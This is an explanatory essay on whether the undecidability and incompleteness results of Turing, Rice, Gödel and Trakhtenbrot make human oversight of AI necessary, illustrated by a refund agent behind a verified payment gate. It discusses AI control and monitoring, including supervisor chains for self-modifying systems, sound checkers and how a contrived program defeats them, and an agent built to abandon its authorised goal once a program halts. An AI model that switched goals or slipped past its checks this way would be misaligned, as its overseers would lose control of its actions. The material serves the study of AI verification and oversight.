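# Does the incompleteness of formal verification make human oversight of AI necessary?

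## What does it mean to say that human oversight is structurally necessary?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a computer program or a circuit, meets a written specification in every case the system's description allows, whereas testing checks only some inputs. Engineers have long used formal verification where faults are very expensive, for instance in processor designs, an operating-system kernel and a C compiler. Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to direct and check AI systems. They set goals, review specifications, approve or stop actions, and answer for the results.

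Some writers argue that human judgement must always have a place in overseeing AI because no proof can cover everything that matters about an AI system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, gave the argument its newest form, calling human judgement a structural requirement of AI systems that serve human purposes. A structural need comes from the nature of the problem, so no improvement in tools would remove it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes the more modest recommendation that humans oversee self-improving AI "unless and until" there is a strong safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. That need may be urgent, but it is not structural, because a strong safety case would remove it.

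### What a proof establishes

A verifier works from three inputs. S is a description of the system. E is the world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the designers assume the system will act. P is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier tries to prove that S, running in E, satisfies P. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a research programme for AI safety based on much the same parts, but it also allows guarantees weaker than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

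For example, an AI agent might answer a shop's customers and issue refunds, under a rule that it must never pay any customer more than 500 euros in total. The agent, S, consists of a language model, which reads the complaints and requests payments, and a gate, a few lines of ordinary code that every request has to pass through. The gate keeps a running total T(c) for each customer c, starting at zero. When the model requests a positive amount x for c, the gate pays only if T(c) + x ≤ 500, and then adds x to T(c). The world model E contains four assumptions: money leaves the shop only through the gate, the payment service carries out each order exactly once, requests arrive one at a time, and every customer has a single customer number. P is the statement that at every moment of every possible run, the total paid to any customer is at most 500 euros.

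The proof is by induction. Before the first request every total is zero, so P holds. Suppose P holds before some request. If the gate refuses, no total changes. If it pays, the new total is T(c) + x, which the gate has just checked against the cap of 500. Either way P still holds, so it holds after any number of requests. The proof doesn't depend on what happens inside the language model, so the cap holds even if a customer has tricked the model or it is producing nonsense. The proof does depend on its assumptions. For example, if two requests can arrive together and the customer has already received 300 euros, two refunds of 150 could each pass the check before either one updated the total, leaving the customer with 600.

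Proofs about real software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, too long for anyone to trust just by reading them. Instead, a small program called a proof checker checks them, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. Lean and Rocq, two systems for writing proofs, each have a checker at their core. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, puts such a core at a few thousand lines, which is short enough for people to audit completely. Since the checker examines only the proof, it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI model wrote it.

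*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verification algorithm sound if it is never wrong when it reports that a property holds, and complete if it never misses a property that does hold. In a safety check, reporting that the property holds means approving the system. A check could be sound just by rejecting every refund agent, which would make it useless, or complete just by approving every one, which would be dangerous. Both terms are relative to the three inputs, S, E and P, so a check can be sound and complete even if E bears little resemblance to the actual shop.

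### Four senses of "incomplete"

People who call verification incomplete can mean quite different things by it, and the refund agent helps to keep them apart.

**No algorithm settles every case.** An online marketplace might want one program that can read any refund agent's code and always answer correctly whether that agent could ever overpay. No such program can exist, because the question is undecidable. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a related result, that no fixed formal verifier certifies every case that complies with a policy. But the limit applies to all possible agents taken together, and a particular agent may still be easy to verify. The proof for the agent with the gate took one paragraph. A marketplace with a sound check would have to turn away some harmless agents, but it would not have to admit any that could overpay.

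**A proof exists but takes too much work.** Suppose the shop removes the gate and wants to prove that no customer message can make the language model itself request too much. If a message can contain up to 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, trying every possible message would settle the question in principle, but the number of messages has about 4,700 digits. Cleverer methods avoid checking inputs one by one, but the computation they need can also grow too fast to be practical. Such problems are called intractable. Human labour can be an obstacle too. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). This work can be reduced, and a simpler design, such as the gate, sometimes avoids it altogether.

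**The specification or the world model leaves out something that matters.** The world model E is wrong if a customer can open a second account under another e-mail address and collect 1,000 euros, or if the payment service can lose its connection, repeat an order and pay twice. The specification P can be wrong too. It does not mention gift vouchers, so the agent may hand out any number of them, and an agent that refuses every refund satisfies it. The proof remains valid in all these cases. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) distinguishes soundness relative to a formalisation from fidelity to the requirement behind it, and the refund proof has only soundness.

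Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the two kinds of omission the requirement gap and the model gap, and argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either is closed. For the model gap, they reason that a fuller description of the world is just another model, and a proof within it cannot show that nothing important lies outside it. They allow exceptions, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Its specification can state the right answer exactly and its model can list all 65,536 pairs of inputs, so both gaps close for the arithmetic. Power consumption or behaviour at high temperature would still need a new specification and a new model.

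**Nobody with authority has settled the standard.** Is the 500 euros a limit per year or for life? Does a family at one address count as one customer? If a 700-euro washing machine arrives broken and the law entitles the buyer to the full price, which rule takes priority? The finance department and the complaints desk may well disagree. Until someone with the authority decides, there is no right answer, and a longer proof or a better sensor cannot provide one. This differs from forgetting the vouchers, where the shop's managers knew what they wanted but failed to write it down.

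The line is not always clear, because people often discover what they want only when a case comes up. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a firm that may not see the need for human approval until its agent has processed its first four-figure refund. De Moura is optimistic about proofs but also asks who decides what "correct" means, since the specification of a voting system or a medical device contains values as well as logic.

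### What the people would be doing

"Human oversight" also covers several jobs, and an argument for one need not support another.

| Role | In the refund example | When |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | The owner decides that there will be a cap, and how high | Before launch and at each change of policy |
| Reviewing specifications | An employee compares P and E with what the owner meant and how payments really work | Before launch and after changes |
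| Approving actions | A clerk clears refunds before any money moves | During operation |
| Watching and stopping | An operator follows the payments and can switch the agent off | During operation |
| Signing off | A named manager answers for the results | At release and afterwards |

A common shorthand sorts these jobs by their distance from the individual decision. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Each position has a weakness, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Approval in the loop is the strongest and slowest form of oversight, and it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring on the loop depends on vigilance, which fades over time. Review from over the loop can handle large numbers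 of decisions but detects harm to individuals late.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for review after the fact or at the level of governance. By their definitions, the clerk who clears refunds exercises control rather than oversight. They object, with some justification, that laws and standards conflate the two. The debate about structural necessity mostly does the same, using "oversight" for all five jobs.

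### The argument, step by step

Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Automated checks of an AI system, proofs included, are incomplete.
2. What they miss calls for judgement.
3. Only people can supply that judgement.
4. Therefore people must stay in the oversight of AI systems, however good the tools become.

The argument is valid only if "incomplete" keeps the same meaning throughout, which is difficult. Premise 1 is most secure when it rests on the theorem that no algorithm can settle certain questions in every case. But a shopkeeper has no obvious way to answer those questions either, so premise 3 is then doubtful. If verification is incomplete because it takes too much computation, premise 2 is doubtful, since a faster computer or a simpler design may be all the shop needs. If it is incomplete because the world model omits a fact, that fact may be in a bank record,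 which a machine can fetch.

Premise 3 seems most plausible where nobody has settled the standard. But in that case the incompleteness of verification adds little to the argument, because someone would have to choose the 500-euro figure even if proofs took no effort and world models were perfect.

There is also an unstated premise that somebody must fill the gap. The shop could instead refuse to run any agent it cannot prove safe, or tolerate an occasional overpayment. Someone would have to adopt either policy, but a person would not have to judge each doubtful case.

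The conclusion also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a person must be involved at some point, such as the owner who set the cap and has not looked at the agent since. On the strong reading, a person must check the system while it operates. Evidence for the weak conclusion is not evidence for the strong one. For example, a clerk doesn't need to approve every 20-euro refund just because a person had to set the cap.

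Most of the argument's recent defenders claim only the weak conclusion as a general rule. Li and colleagues let machines take over routine checking and execution, but reserve the authority to set and revise goals for people. Krentsel and colleagues want accountable humans to keep consequential decisions "for the foreseeable future", but add that this does not require them to review every step. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write, defend and test software, leaves people with accountability, authority over the specification, and a last-resort power to halt the system. "None of these three functions requires a person to approve individual actions."

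Manheim and Homewood come closer to the strong conclusion. They write that some ongoing human oversight is necessary to the extent that limits set in advance are incompletely formalised. But this claim is conditional. They accept that fuel-injector pumps, which work too fast for anyone to supervise, run safely on automatic control because engineers can formalise all the relevant scenarios.

### The case against

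The strongest opposing argument begins with the point that nobody needs a checker for every conceivable program. Engineers choose what to build, and can choose designs that have proofs, as the shop did with its gate. AI makes the proofs easy to produce, and the proof checker rejects the bad ones. The specification remains, but it is usually much easier to write than the proof, and AI systems can help to draft it, explain it in plain language and look for cases in which it gives absurd results. Facts about the world can come from logs, sensors and trials. Any judgement still needed should come from a reviewer that does not share the builder's blind spots, and that reviewer need not be human. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats this last point as the most serious objection to its own case.

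Kleppmann holds much of this view. He expects the writing of proofs to become fully automatic within a few years, after which people would read AI-written code as rarely as they now read the machine code a compiler produces. The hard part would then be the specification. He thinks AI could help with that too, and he considers the risk of losing something in translation "manageable". Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that AI-powered theorem proving could make provably safe systems increasingly routine. Martin Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes furthest, claiming that coding agents can already meet every stated goal of human code review, faster and on a larger scale.

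None of them removes people entirely. Tegmark and Omohundro want systems that provably satisfy "human-specified requirements". Monperrus keeps human oversight for high-stakes matters, including security-critical code in regulated systems and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose programme relies on proof more than most, say that collective deliberation should ideally determine how much risk society accepts. The two camps therefore directly disagree about the strong conclusion, but they differ mainly about whether the weak one is permanent.

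Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, takes a position between them, in which the verifier checks the answer and a person checks the question. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean would check the hundreds of pages of proof, and a person would check that one short formal statement correctly expresses the theorem. Miranda does not know whether machines could also learn to ask the question, but suspects that any limit has less to do with capability than with machines not being human, since knowing what a person wants may be inseparable from being one.

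## Which questions about a program can no algorithm settle?

The marketplace that wants to vet every refund agent's code is limited by a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. No algorithm can correctly determine in a finite time, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. This is known as the halting problem. Running the program and waiting gives an answer only if it halts, because a program that is still running after a year might halt tomorrow or never.

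Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program halts on any given input. We could then use H to write a second program, D, which takes a program's code as input and runs H to determine whether that program would halt if given its own code. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of H's output, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

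### An agent that keeps its goal until a program halts

Li and colleagues turn this into a result about AI oversight. Choose any program Q, with its input fixed, and build an agent A(Q) that works like this:

1. It starts with the goal its owner authorised, such as paying refunds within the cap.
2. At each step it simulates one more instruction of Q.
3. If Q has not halted yet, the agent does what the authorised goal requires.
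4. Once Q has halted, the agent switches to a different goal and never switches back.

The owner can read all of this agent's code, and each step takes only a moment. Yet A(Q) keeps its goal forever exactly when Q never halts. Suppose an algorithm C could take the description of any such agent and always correctly determine whether it keeps its goal forever. We could then find out whether Q halts by mechanically writing out A(Q), running C on it and reversing the answer. C would then solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist either.

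Adding more checkers doesn't help, because a committee of checking programs and the program that combines their votes form one larger program, to which the same argument applies. But Li and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply to checkers that may abstain, that cover only a restricted class of systems, or that check only a fixed number of future steps.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same construction, a program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe, to show that the limit is one-sided. Seeing the safe open proves a violation, but seeing it stay closed for a thousand steps does not prove that it will never open. One of the paper's examples checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still unresolved in November 2026, is that no such number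 exists. The program is short and easy to read, but nobody can certify it as safe without proving the conjecture.

Some rules are even harder to check, because a finite record can show neither that an agent obeys them nor that it has broken them. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, the next customer may wait forever, and a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer. Requiring an answer within two days would make breaches visible. Pérez-Acle proves that a finite record also can't confirm or refute secrecy, in the sense that an agent's published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it holds.

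### What Rice, Gödel and Trakhtenbrot add

In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice extended Turing's result about halting to almost all properties of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

To prove this, suppose that a program that runs forever without output lacks the property (if it has the property, swap "has" and "lacks" in what follows), and let G be a program that has it. For any program Q, we can write a new program that first runs Q with its output hidden and then does what G does. If Q halts, the new program behaves like G and has the property. If Q never halts, the new program runs forever without output, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property for all programs would therefore solve the halting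 problem.

"Never pays a customer more than 500 euros" is a property of this kind, so no algorithm can check it correctly for every program. A simple search of the program's text can settle whether it contains a payment instruction. A program without one never pays anybody, so checking the text can still establish a fact about behaviour, but this check fails to approve programs that contain a payment instruction and use it properly.

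Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems of 1931 are about proofs rather than programs. They apply to any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic. A formal system here is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could list, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that every such system has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor refute (the first theorem), and that no such system can prove its own consistency (the second).

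A contrived example shows how this affects safety. Between customers, a shop's refund agent searches through every possible proof in the logic that the shop uses for verification, and it empties the shop's account if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the logic is consistent, the agent never empties the account. But proving that within the same logic would amount to proving the logic's own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. A stronger logic can prove that the agent is safe, but it can't do the same for a similar agent that searches the stronger logic's own proofs.

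Pérez-Acle constructs a similar program for any sound checker. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound checker can never issue that certificate, so the program never acts, which makes it safe but uncertified. The program is longer than the checker by a roughly constant amount. For four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the difference was 938 to 949 characters.

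No single proof system can certify every safe program. But Gödel's theorems do not imply that the safe programs a system cannot certify include any agent a shop would want. Engineers verified the seL4 kernel in an ordinary proof system.

Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 shows that these limits still matter even though real machines are finite. It concerns finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as a computer's states and the steps that connect them. For any one such structure, a computer can check any statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") by going through the objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can even list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. His proof uses a statement that describes a complete run of a program Q, from its first step to its halt, so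 that some finite structure fits the description exactly when Q halts. The theorem therefore rules out a general method for showing that systems are safe on every finite computer, however large, but it doesn't prevent a shop from checking its own computer.

### The case that general AI is unverifiable

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines these theorems to argue that nobody can verify a general AI system, meaning one that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code without restriction.

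The first result, a trilemma, is that no verifier for such systems can be sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to use) all at once. For a single finite system, the answer always exists in principle, but for the worst specifications, finding it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. Most complexity theorists believe that some of these problems have no fast solution. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that the question is undecidable for all finite systems taken together.

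The trilemma doesn't determine whether to give up soundness, completeness or speed. A checker that gives up completeness can still be sound and fast, which is enough for the marketplace. The hardness concerns worst-case specifications, as Gumbau Mezquita also accepts, and the refund cap is far from the worst case.

The second result concerns systems that modify themselves. Let Φ be the rule that turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x). Gumbau Mezquita asks for an algorithm that can tell, for every x, whether x keeps its safety status under Φ, meaning that x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. If the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, then keeping safety status is a property of a program's behaviour. If Φ also turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one while leaving some other program's status unchanged, then some programs have this property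 and others lack it. Under these two conditions, no algorithm can decide the property, by Rice's theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion, that even if the present version is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be. This does not follow, because the proof relies on programs that were unsafe from the start. The paper's example of a suitable rule, Φ, is a counterexample. "Safe" there means giving an output for every input, and Φ produces a version that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe can therefore be certain that the next one won't be.

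The stronger conclusion does hold for other rules. Suppose "safe" means answering 0 to the input 0, and the next version responds to the input 0 the way the present version responds to the input 1. Knowing that the present version is safe then doesn't help, because predicting whether the next one is safe means predicting what an arbitrary program does with the input 1. So unrestricted self-modification is an obstacle for some rules of change, but not all.

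Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour, but the refund agent seems to be a counterexample. Its language model could retrain itself every night and behave differently every day, and the 500-euro cap would still hold, provided that no change can alter the gate or open another route to the money. Gumbau Mezquita's discussion of containment allows for such cases. The theorem may not apply to a system that can make only certain kinds of change, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

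The third result is about using AI systems to supervise each other, with a second system watching the first, a third watching the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita sees a dilemma here. A supervisor weaker than the system it audits can observe only part of that system's behaviour, so a harmful change can go unnoticed in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to observe everything must itself be a general AI, and then nobody can certify that it will stay reliable as it changes. Adding another supervisor above it raises the same problem for the new one.

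Both halves of the dilemma depend on the kind of supervisor. In the formal definition, the weak supervisor judges a system only by its behavior on a limited set of inputs, which amounts to testing. A verifier that reads the code can do more, and the proof of the refund cap covers infinitely many sequences of requests without running any of them. The strong supervisor is assumed to modify itself, but the proof checker at the core of Lean does not, and its few thousand lines can check proofs about far larger programs. The dilemma is therefore a problem for AI reviewers that judge other systems by watching them, or that keep rewriting themselves. It gives no special role to people, since Gumbau Mezquita counts human overseers among the weak supervisors.

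### From "no algorithm" to "this program"

Turing's argument shows that for every checker there is some program on which it fails. But there is no program on which every checker fails, because either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" will be right. How hard it is to find out which one is right depends on the program. For the refund agent with its gate, a paragraph was enough. For the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, nobody knew the answer in November 2026.

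*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It argues from Gödel's theorems and the halting problem that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably, and concludes that "perfect alignment of agentic AI systems is mathematically unattainable". The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can be unpredictable in most respects and still come with firm guarantees in others. Nobody can predict what the refund agent's language model will write next, but the cap still holds. And even if no algorithm can sort a whole class of agents into aligned and misaligned ones, that doesn't mean any particular agent is misaligned, let alone all of them. The paper's experiments, ten ethical debates among language models, measure how easily the models sway one another, not whether perfect alignment is possible.

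Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite lesson from Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They argue that many AI systems may have no proof of alignment, but infinitely many others do, and that developers should build those.

The hard cases also seem to be rare among programs not designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the violating programs, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a slightly smaller language, and sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe.

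Random instructions are a poor guide to what a capable AI system would write, especially one trying to get past a checker. But such an attempt achieves little against a sound checker that may refuse programs. Pérez-Acle's self-referring program beats the checker only in the sense that the checker rejects it even though it is harmless.

### Restricting what has to be checked

The theorems stop applying if one drops any of several assumptions, and every way of doing so has a cost.

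Melo and colleagues start with components proven to have the desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, so every system built this way has the property too. For example, a standard neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If its input has L bits, a checker can settle whether all its outputs are acceptable by trying all 2^L inputs, but in practice there are usually too many to try.

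Melo and colleagues propose a practical filter. A judge function J(i, o) says whether output o is acceptable for input i, and if it is not, the system sends a harmless stock reply instead. The combined system always satisfies J, however bad the network is. But somebody has to write J, which they consider the main difficulty.

Agents raise another problem because they call a model repeatedly in a loop. The loop may never end, and a judge of single outputs does not assess their combined effect. Melo and colleagues suggest stopping the agent after a set number of steps, but this also cuts off long tasks that were going well. Alternatively, they suggest adding a penalty that grows with time to the agent's objective. But the penalty stops only an agent that pursues the stated objective, and they show that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary system does so.

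If an agent can run for at most T steps, a checker can run it for T steps and see what happens. Pérez-Acle shows that, on some programs, a checker that is always right must take nearly that long. The proof uses another contrary program, which runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before step T, the program has time to do the opposite, so the verdict is wrong. Limiting memory instead makes checking no easier, since a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states.

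One of Gumbau Mezquita's two objections to Melo and colleagues' reliance on finite systems is that checking even a single finite system can take an impossible amount of work. This is right, and Melo and colleagues say much the same. They want limits tight enough to leave something like 2^80 possibilities to check rather than 2^1,000,000, though even 2^80 is enormous.

The other objection is that a certificate for one finite system does not carry over to the next version the system turns itself into. The owner can check each new version when it appears, but as Gumbau Mezquita points out, the system then has to wait for the result after every change or run unchecked for a while. The wait may hardly matter for an agent that updates itself once a month, but it would matter a great deal for one that changes every second.

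Letting a checker return "don't know" is already common practice. Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system through a mechanism called eBPF, whose verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. Under another scheme, proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof that it is safe, so the receiving computer only needs to check the proof.

Pérez-Acle proves that any sound checker of this kind rejects infinitely many good programs. A crude check can reject a large share of the safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a rule that accepts a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. Across every possible miniature machine with three states, the rule accepted 71.9% of the safe ones. With five states, it accepted 47.3%.

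However, a gatekeeper rarely has to admit every safe program. Suppose P is the set of all safe programs, O is the set the gatekeeper must admit, and A is the set it does admit. Pérez-Acle's condition is O ⊆ A ⊆ P, meaning that the gatekeeper admits everything it must and nothing unsafe. If the marketplace promises admission only to agents that use its standard gate, it only needs to check that the gate is there and that payments can't bypass it. Sellers of other agents can add the gate or go elsewhere. A person still has to decide what the marketplace promises, but doesn't have to judge the doubtful cases.

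### Checking requests instead of programs

The gate is the fourth way out. For any program Q, we can build an agent R(Q) that pays ordinary refunds while it simulates Q, and requests 600 euros for the next customer once Q has halted. No algorithm can decide, for every Q, whether R(Q) will ever request too much. But if R(Q) is behind the gate, the induction from the shop's proof works unchanged for every Q, whether or not it halts, because the gate only adds two numbers and compares the result with 500.

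This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the theorem applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack, and every agent behind the gate respects the cap. The shop still doesn't know whether a given agent would try to overpay, but it no longer needs to. However, the gate can only block payments. It can't make an agent pay a customer who is owed money, so it can't enforce the rule that every valid claim must eventually succeed.

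*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) generalises the idea. McCann works for Mashin, the company behind the system that the proofs describe, so the practical claims call for some caution. McCann proposes that an agent's code should have no direct access to the outside world. The code can perform any computation, but to send an e-mail or move money it must submit a structured request, which a separate component allows or refuses. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because the theorem concerns what a program will do. The component only examines the request, which is a finite piece of data, so it can always answer a question such as "is the amount at most 500?"

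McCann describes an agent whose outgoing e-mails are filtered but whose web browsing is not. The agent can query a database for private data and then leak it inside a web address. If every action had to pass the boundary, the web request would be checked too, but the rule there would still have to detect the disguised data to stop the leak.

The central theorem of *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026), checked in Rocq, is that any program run through the boundary satisfies a formal safety condition. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because it tracks only a single flag that becomes true after any check, passed or failed, and stays true. A program that failed one check and then sent out anything at all would satisfy it. McCann's boundary prevents this by checking every request separately and blocking those that fail, but the safety condition does not capture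 that.

A later paper, McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, states the stronger property, that no action happens unless the boundary has allowed that specific request. The two papers describe the same 454 machine-checked theorems. McCann also compared the running software with the proved specification on more than 70,000 random sequences of requests. The 188th sequence exposed a bug that ordinary tests had missed, in a part of the software that the proofs did not cover. After the bug was fixed, the software matched the specification on every sequence. Such guarantees always rest on a trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Here it includes the operating system, the hardware and the software that turns the proved code into a running program.

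*Intent-Driven Computing* uses a refund agent as its test case. In a simulation of 200 customer requests, the agent submitted 847 requests for action. The boundary allowed 423, refused 312 and held 112 for a person's approval because the amounts were above a threshold. McCann then replayed the record with the refund limit raised from 500 to 1,000 dollars, and 89 of the 312 refused requests would have gone through. The simulation shows that the mechanism works and that a shop can try out a new rule on old data, but it doesn't show that either limit was a good one.

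McCann states that the boundary enforces whatever policy it has, good or bad, and that a harmful plan will pass if each of its steps is allowed. The shop's refund cap works because the gate keeps a running total for each customer. A rule that only limited each payment to 500 euros would be just as easy to check and to prove, but it would let the agent pay the same customer 500 euros ten times.

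## Are people free of the limits that bind machines?

Turing's proof shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will keep its goal forever. The proof does not cover people, so concluding that a person must decide means assuming that people can answer such questions where algorithms fail. In some cases they can't. For example, no one knows whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will ever stop.

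Some mathematicians and philosophers have nevertheless argued that human insight goes beyond any fixed set of rules. The discussion starts with Turing's later work, which Li and colleagues use to introduce their case for human judgement.

### Turing's ladder of logics

Gödel's second theorem suggests a way to strengthen any system it applies to. Such a system, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency, but someone who believes in the system can add its consistency as a new axiom. Welch describes the resulting sequence of systems in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and let Con(T) be the statement that T is consistent. Then T₁ is T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ is T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on, each stronger than the one before. T_ω follows all the finite steps and combines their axioms. Ordinals are numbers that continue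 the count past the finite ones, and ω is the first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and the rest. T_ω can't prove its own consistency either, so the sequence continues with T_ω+1.

In his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Turing asked whether every true statement of a certain kind can be proved on some rung. To list the axioms on a rung above the finite ones, a computer needs a notation, a piece of code that describes how to reach that rung from below. Such a rung has many notations, and what one can prove there depends on the notation used. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) states Turing's main result in modern terms. For any true statement of the form "every whole number passes this test", where a computer can run the test on each number, some notation for rung ω + 1 makes the statement provable.

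This result only appears to get round Gödel, because its proof relies on a trick, as a simplified version shows. Suppose a program lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, before listing each one, tests the next even number, starting from 4. If it ever finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it adds the axiom 0 = 1. The resulting system, L, is Peano arithmetic if Goldbach's conjecture is true and is inconsistent if the conjecture is false. Peano arithmetic can prove that L is inconsistent if the conjecture is false, so anyone who accepts L's consistency, Con(L), as an axiom can prove Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines. But to know that L is consistent, they must already know that the program never adds 0 = 1, which is equivalent to Goldbach's conjecture.

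Turing moved the difficulty from the list of axioms to the notation. He wrote that "this completeness theorem as usual is of no value," because accepting the notation amounts to assuming the theorem being proved.

Solomon Feferman's later results are similar. Turing had conjectured that a stronger ladder would reach every truth of arithmetic. Each rung of this ladder adds, for each individual statement, the principle that the statement is true if the rung below proves it. Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962, but he also proved that a further strengthening succeeds, in which the principle covers all numbers at once: for any property, every number that provably has it does have it. He also showed that a single path up the ladder, with one notation for each rung, can reach every arithmetical truth. But picking out such a path is harder than picking out the truths themselves, as *On the hierarchy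 of natural theories* (2021) points out, so a person who could recognise the path would need to know more than they could learn by following it.

Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes spontaneous judgements that do not come from conscious reasoning, and ingenuity arranges propositions and diagrams so that the intuitive steps become hard to doubt. In a formal system, mathematicians use intuition to accept the axioms and rules, and ingenuity to choose which steps to take. Exhaustive search can replace ingenuity, since a machine can go through all possible proofs in order. The AI systems that proved long-open conjectures in 2026 did not need to search exhaustively. On Turing's ladder, intuition is still needed to recognise valid notations, which no algorithm can do correctly in every case.

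Li and colleagues see the same divide in AI oversight, between applying rules and accepting the premises they start from. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that people are good at deciding which premises to accept. Turing wrote that intuitive judgements are "by no means invariably correct", and he wanted a logic that relied on them as little as possible. According to *Alan Turing and the mathematical objection*, he also thought that a computer could learn or discover new rules and so get past the limits, as human mathematicians presumably do.

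### Lucas, Penrose and the consistent mathematician

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. His argument, which Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, sets out and criticises, has these steps:

1. Suppose a machine M produces exactly the mathematical statements that a human mind can establish as true.
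2. M's output is then the set of theorems of some formal system S.
3. Gödel's method yields a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.
4. M therefore never produces G, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So M does not match the mind after all, and the same argument works against any other machine.

The problem is in the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that if S is consistent, then G is true. S can prove this conditional too, so the person has no advantage yet. To go further than the machine, the person must know that S is consistent. Since S is supposed to contain everything the person can establish, the person would have to know that their own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

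The philosophers Paul Benacerraf and Hilary Putnam objected that Lucas had simply assumed that people are consistent. Lucas had already argued that people can resolve to be consistent by giving up one side of any contradiction they find, and that they have to assume their own consistency to think at all. But resolving to repair contradictions doesn't guarantee that none remain, and an AI prover could follow the same policy. Feferman points out that mathematicians' errors sometimes go undetected for a long time. Even an ideal mathematician who could correct every mistake might not know with mathematical certainty that he was consistent.

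In another reply, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley (1962) applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true. Anyone else can say so without contradiction, and a one-line program can print it. There is such a sentence for every person as well as every machine, so having one doesn't show that something is a machine.

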